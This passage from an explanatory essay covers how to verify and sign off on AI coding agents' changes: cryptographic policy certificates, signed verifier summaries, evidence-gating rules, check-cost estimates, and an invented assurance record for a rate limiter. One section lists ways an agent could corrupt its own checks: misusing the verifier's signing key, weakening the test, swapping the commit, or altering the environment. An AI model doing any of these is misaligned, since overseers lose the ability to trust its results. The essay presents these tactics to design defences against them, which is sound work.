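*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes applying a similar idea to an agent's actions, such as approving an invoice or deploying code. The agent would attach a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfies an agreed policy, and the receiving system would refuse any action whose proof failed. The receiver would not have to trust the agent, examine its internal workings or repeat its computation.

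The method turns a logical statement into arithmetic, with 0 standing for true and any positive number for false:

- "x = y" becomes (x − y)², which is 0 only if the two numbers are equal.
- "P and Q" becomes P + Q, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "P or Q" becomes P × Q, which is 0 if either is 0.
- A condition such as "x < 101" becomes 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't.

Suppose each of the four processes accepts 100 requests in a minute. The statement that every process accepted fewer than 101 becomes 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, so it is true. The ticket's requirement needs another number, T, for the total. It says that T = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ and T < 101. With T = 400, this becomes

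(400 − 400)² + 1 = 1,

so the requirement is false. An agent that entered a total of 100 instead would get (100 − 400)² + 0 = 90,000, which also means false.

The certificate identifies the policy and the proposed action. It also contains the proof, the approved verification settings and the public data needed for the check. The proof shows that data satisfying the equation exist, and it can do so without revealing private data. It relies on cryptographic assumptions and has a very small chance of error.

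Gabbay presents the mathematics and a plan for implementing it, but the resources needed to produce such proofs for real actions have not yet been measured. A certificate also would not show that the policy is good or that the program translating it into equations is free of bugs. The data might also be wrong. If they gave the number of server processes as one, the faulty rate limiter could receive a valid certificate.

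### Signatures from the verifier

Provenance is more useful when the party that signs also did the checking. For example, if an independent server runs a test and signs the result, the signature ties a named check to an exact version of the code.

SLSA's *verification summary* specifies a format for such statements. A verifier checks a package and its attestations against a policy, then signs a summary that contains the package's digest, the verifier's name, the policy, the time and the result ("PASSED" or "FAILED"). Users can then rely on the verifier instead of examining every attestation, but they must accept only particular pairings of signer and verifier. For example, GitHub may sign for GitHub Actions but not for Google's deployment service.

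The meaning of "PASSED" depends on the policy used. The standard results are SLSA levels, so a summary may show only that a package's provenance was in order. An organisation can add its own results, so the shop could define one for packages that pass a test with four server processes.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes stricter rules for deciding when a signed result should count. The result must concern the exact version that is about to go live, and nobody may change the policy once verification has begun. Each source of evidence also has a list of properties that it can establish, and only properties on that list count:

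trusted properties = properties claimed ∩ properties the source can establish.

A unit test can't establish that a person approved a change, and a model's review can't establish that a separate organisation examined it. A gate accepts a claim only if the properties that the passing checks are trusted to establish cover everything the claim requires, and no result contradicts the claim. If the shop required evidence about all four processes together, the agent's test could not satisfy the gate however often it passed, because it can establish only how one process behaves. Koch's paper proposes a design and reports no results from production use.

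A signed result is also worthless if the agent can influence the verifier. The shop would have to protect three things:

- **The key.** An agent that can use the verifier's key can sign a result for a test that never ran. The code being tested runs on the verifier's machines, so the key has to be out of that code's reach too.
- **The inputs.** The agent could weaken the test or have the verifier test a different commit. The shop can keep the test in a repository that the agent can't change and include the digests of both the test and the code in the signed result.
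- **The environment.** If the agent can set the number of processes to one, an honest verifier will run a sound test and sign a misleading pass. A separate machine should also count the accepted requests, because the program under test could misreport them.

### Choosing checks

A check is worth its cost, on average, if

p × d × H > C,

where p is the chance that the change has a fault the other checks would miss, d is the chance that this check finds it, H is the cost of the harm it would prevent and C is the cost of the check. C includes the time people spend on false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent's review costs $3 and an engineer spends another $15 of working time reading its comments. If a change has a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $2,000, and the review finds half of such faults, the expected saving is $100. For a change to a help page with a 1% chance of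 a $50 fault, it is only 25 cents.

Cheaper reviews can still be worthwhile. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna achieved 78% of Opus 5's performance at 21% of the cost. Instructions to explore the repository improved an agent's bug detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by about 10%. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Agents missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file, so those changes need closer human review.

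Automated rebuilding can take little computer time. Dietrich and White's rebuilds took about 24 days on one computer, or roughly three minutes per release for two tools together. Rebuilding makes most sense for packages that many outsiders install, because they are attractive targets. It is much less useful for a change to an internal web page.

Staged release suits most changes to online services if engineers can undo their effects. A change that deletes data or sends payments needs more checking before release. Proof is most worthwhile for small pieces of code that rarely change, have precise requirements and could do great harm if wrong, such as the rules that decide who may read medical records.

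### An assurance record for the rate limiter

Suppose the shop tests the agent's original change with four server processes. The service accepts 400 requests and the test fails. The agent then revises the code so all the processes share one counter in a database. The shop might assemble the following record, also invented, for the revised commit.

| Claim | Check | Who ran it | What was signed | Remaining doubt |
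|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket means 100 requests per clock minute for the whole service | Confirm the wording | The developer who wrote the ticket | Digest of the final text | The shop may need a different limit |
| The code does what the ticket requires | Read the code with the deployment file | An engineer who runs the service, and a review agent that uses another model | Both reviews, with the commit's digest | Both reviewers may have missed the same fault |
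| The shared counter never exceeds 100 | Check a formal proof | A verification server | Digests of the code, the stated property and the proof | The proof assumes that the database handles each update as a single step |
| Four processes together accept at most 100 requests a minute | Send bursts of 1,000 requests and count those accepted | A test server that the agent can't reach | The result, with digests of the commit, test and deployment file | Other traffic patterns or a database failure may cause errors |
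| The package comes from this commit | Rebuild it and compare | A second build service | The commit and the matching package digest | Both services may use the same compromised compiler |
| The package meets the release policy | Check the signed results above | The release gate | A verification summary, with digests of the package and policy | The policy may omit a necessary check |
| The limit holds in production | Release in stages, with an alert if the total exceeds 100 | The monitoring system | Hourly reports of the highest total per minute | Some faults may appear only under conditions that haven't yet occurred |

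The agent's work report and session log don't appear as evidence for any of these claims. They could still help the shop find out why the first version was wrong, especially if it can compare the log with an independent ledger.

A change of a dozen lines usually needs far less checking than this. The easiest checks to leave out are the proof, because the requirement is simple to test, and the second build service, because the shop doesn't distribute the package. If the shop could run only one check, it should be the test with four processes, which takes a few minutes and would have caught the original fault.

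The record also goes out of date. If someone later replaces the database or increases the number of processes to eight, the signature on the test result will still be valid, but the result will no longer describe the service customers use. Koch proposes that each result list the changes that would invalidate it, so the gate can require a new test.
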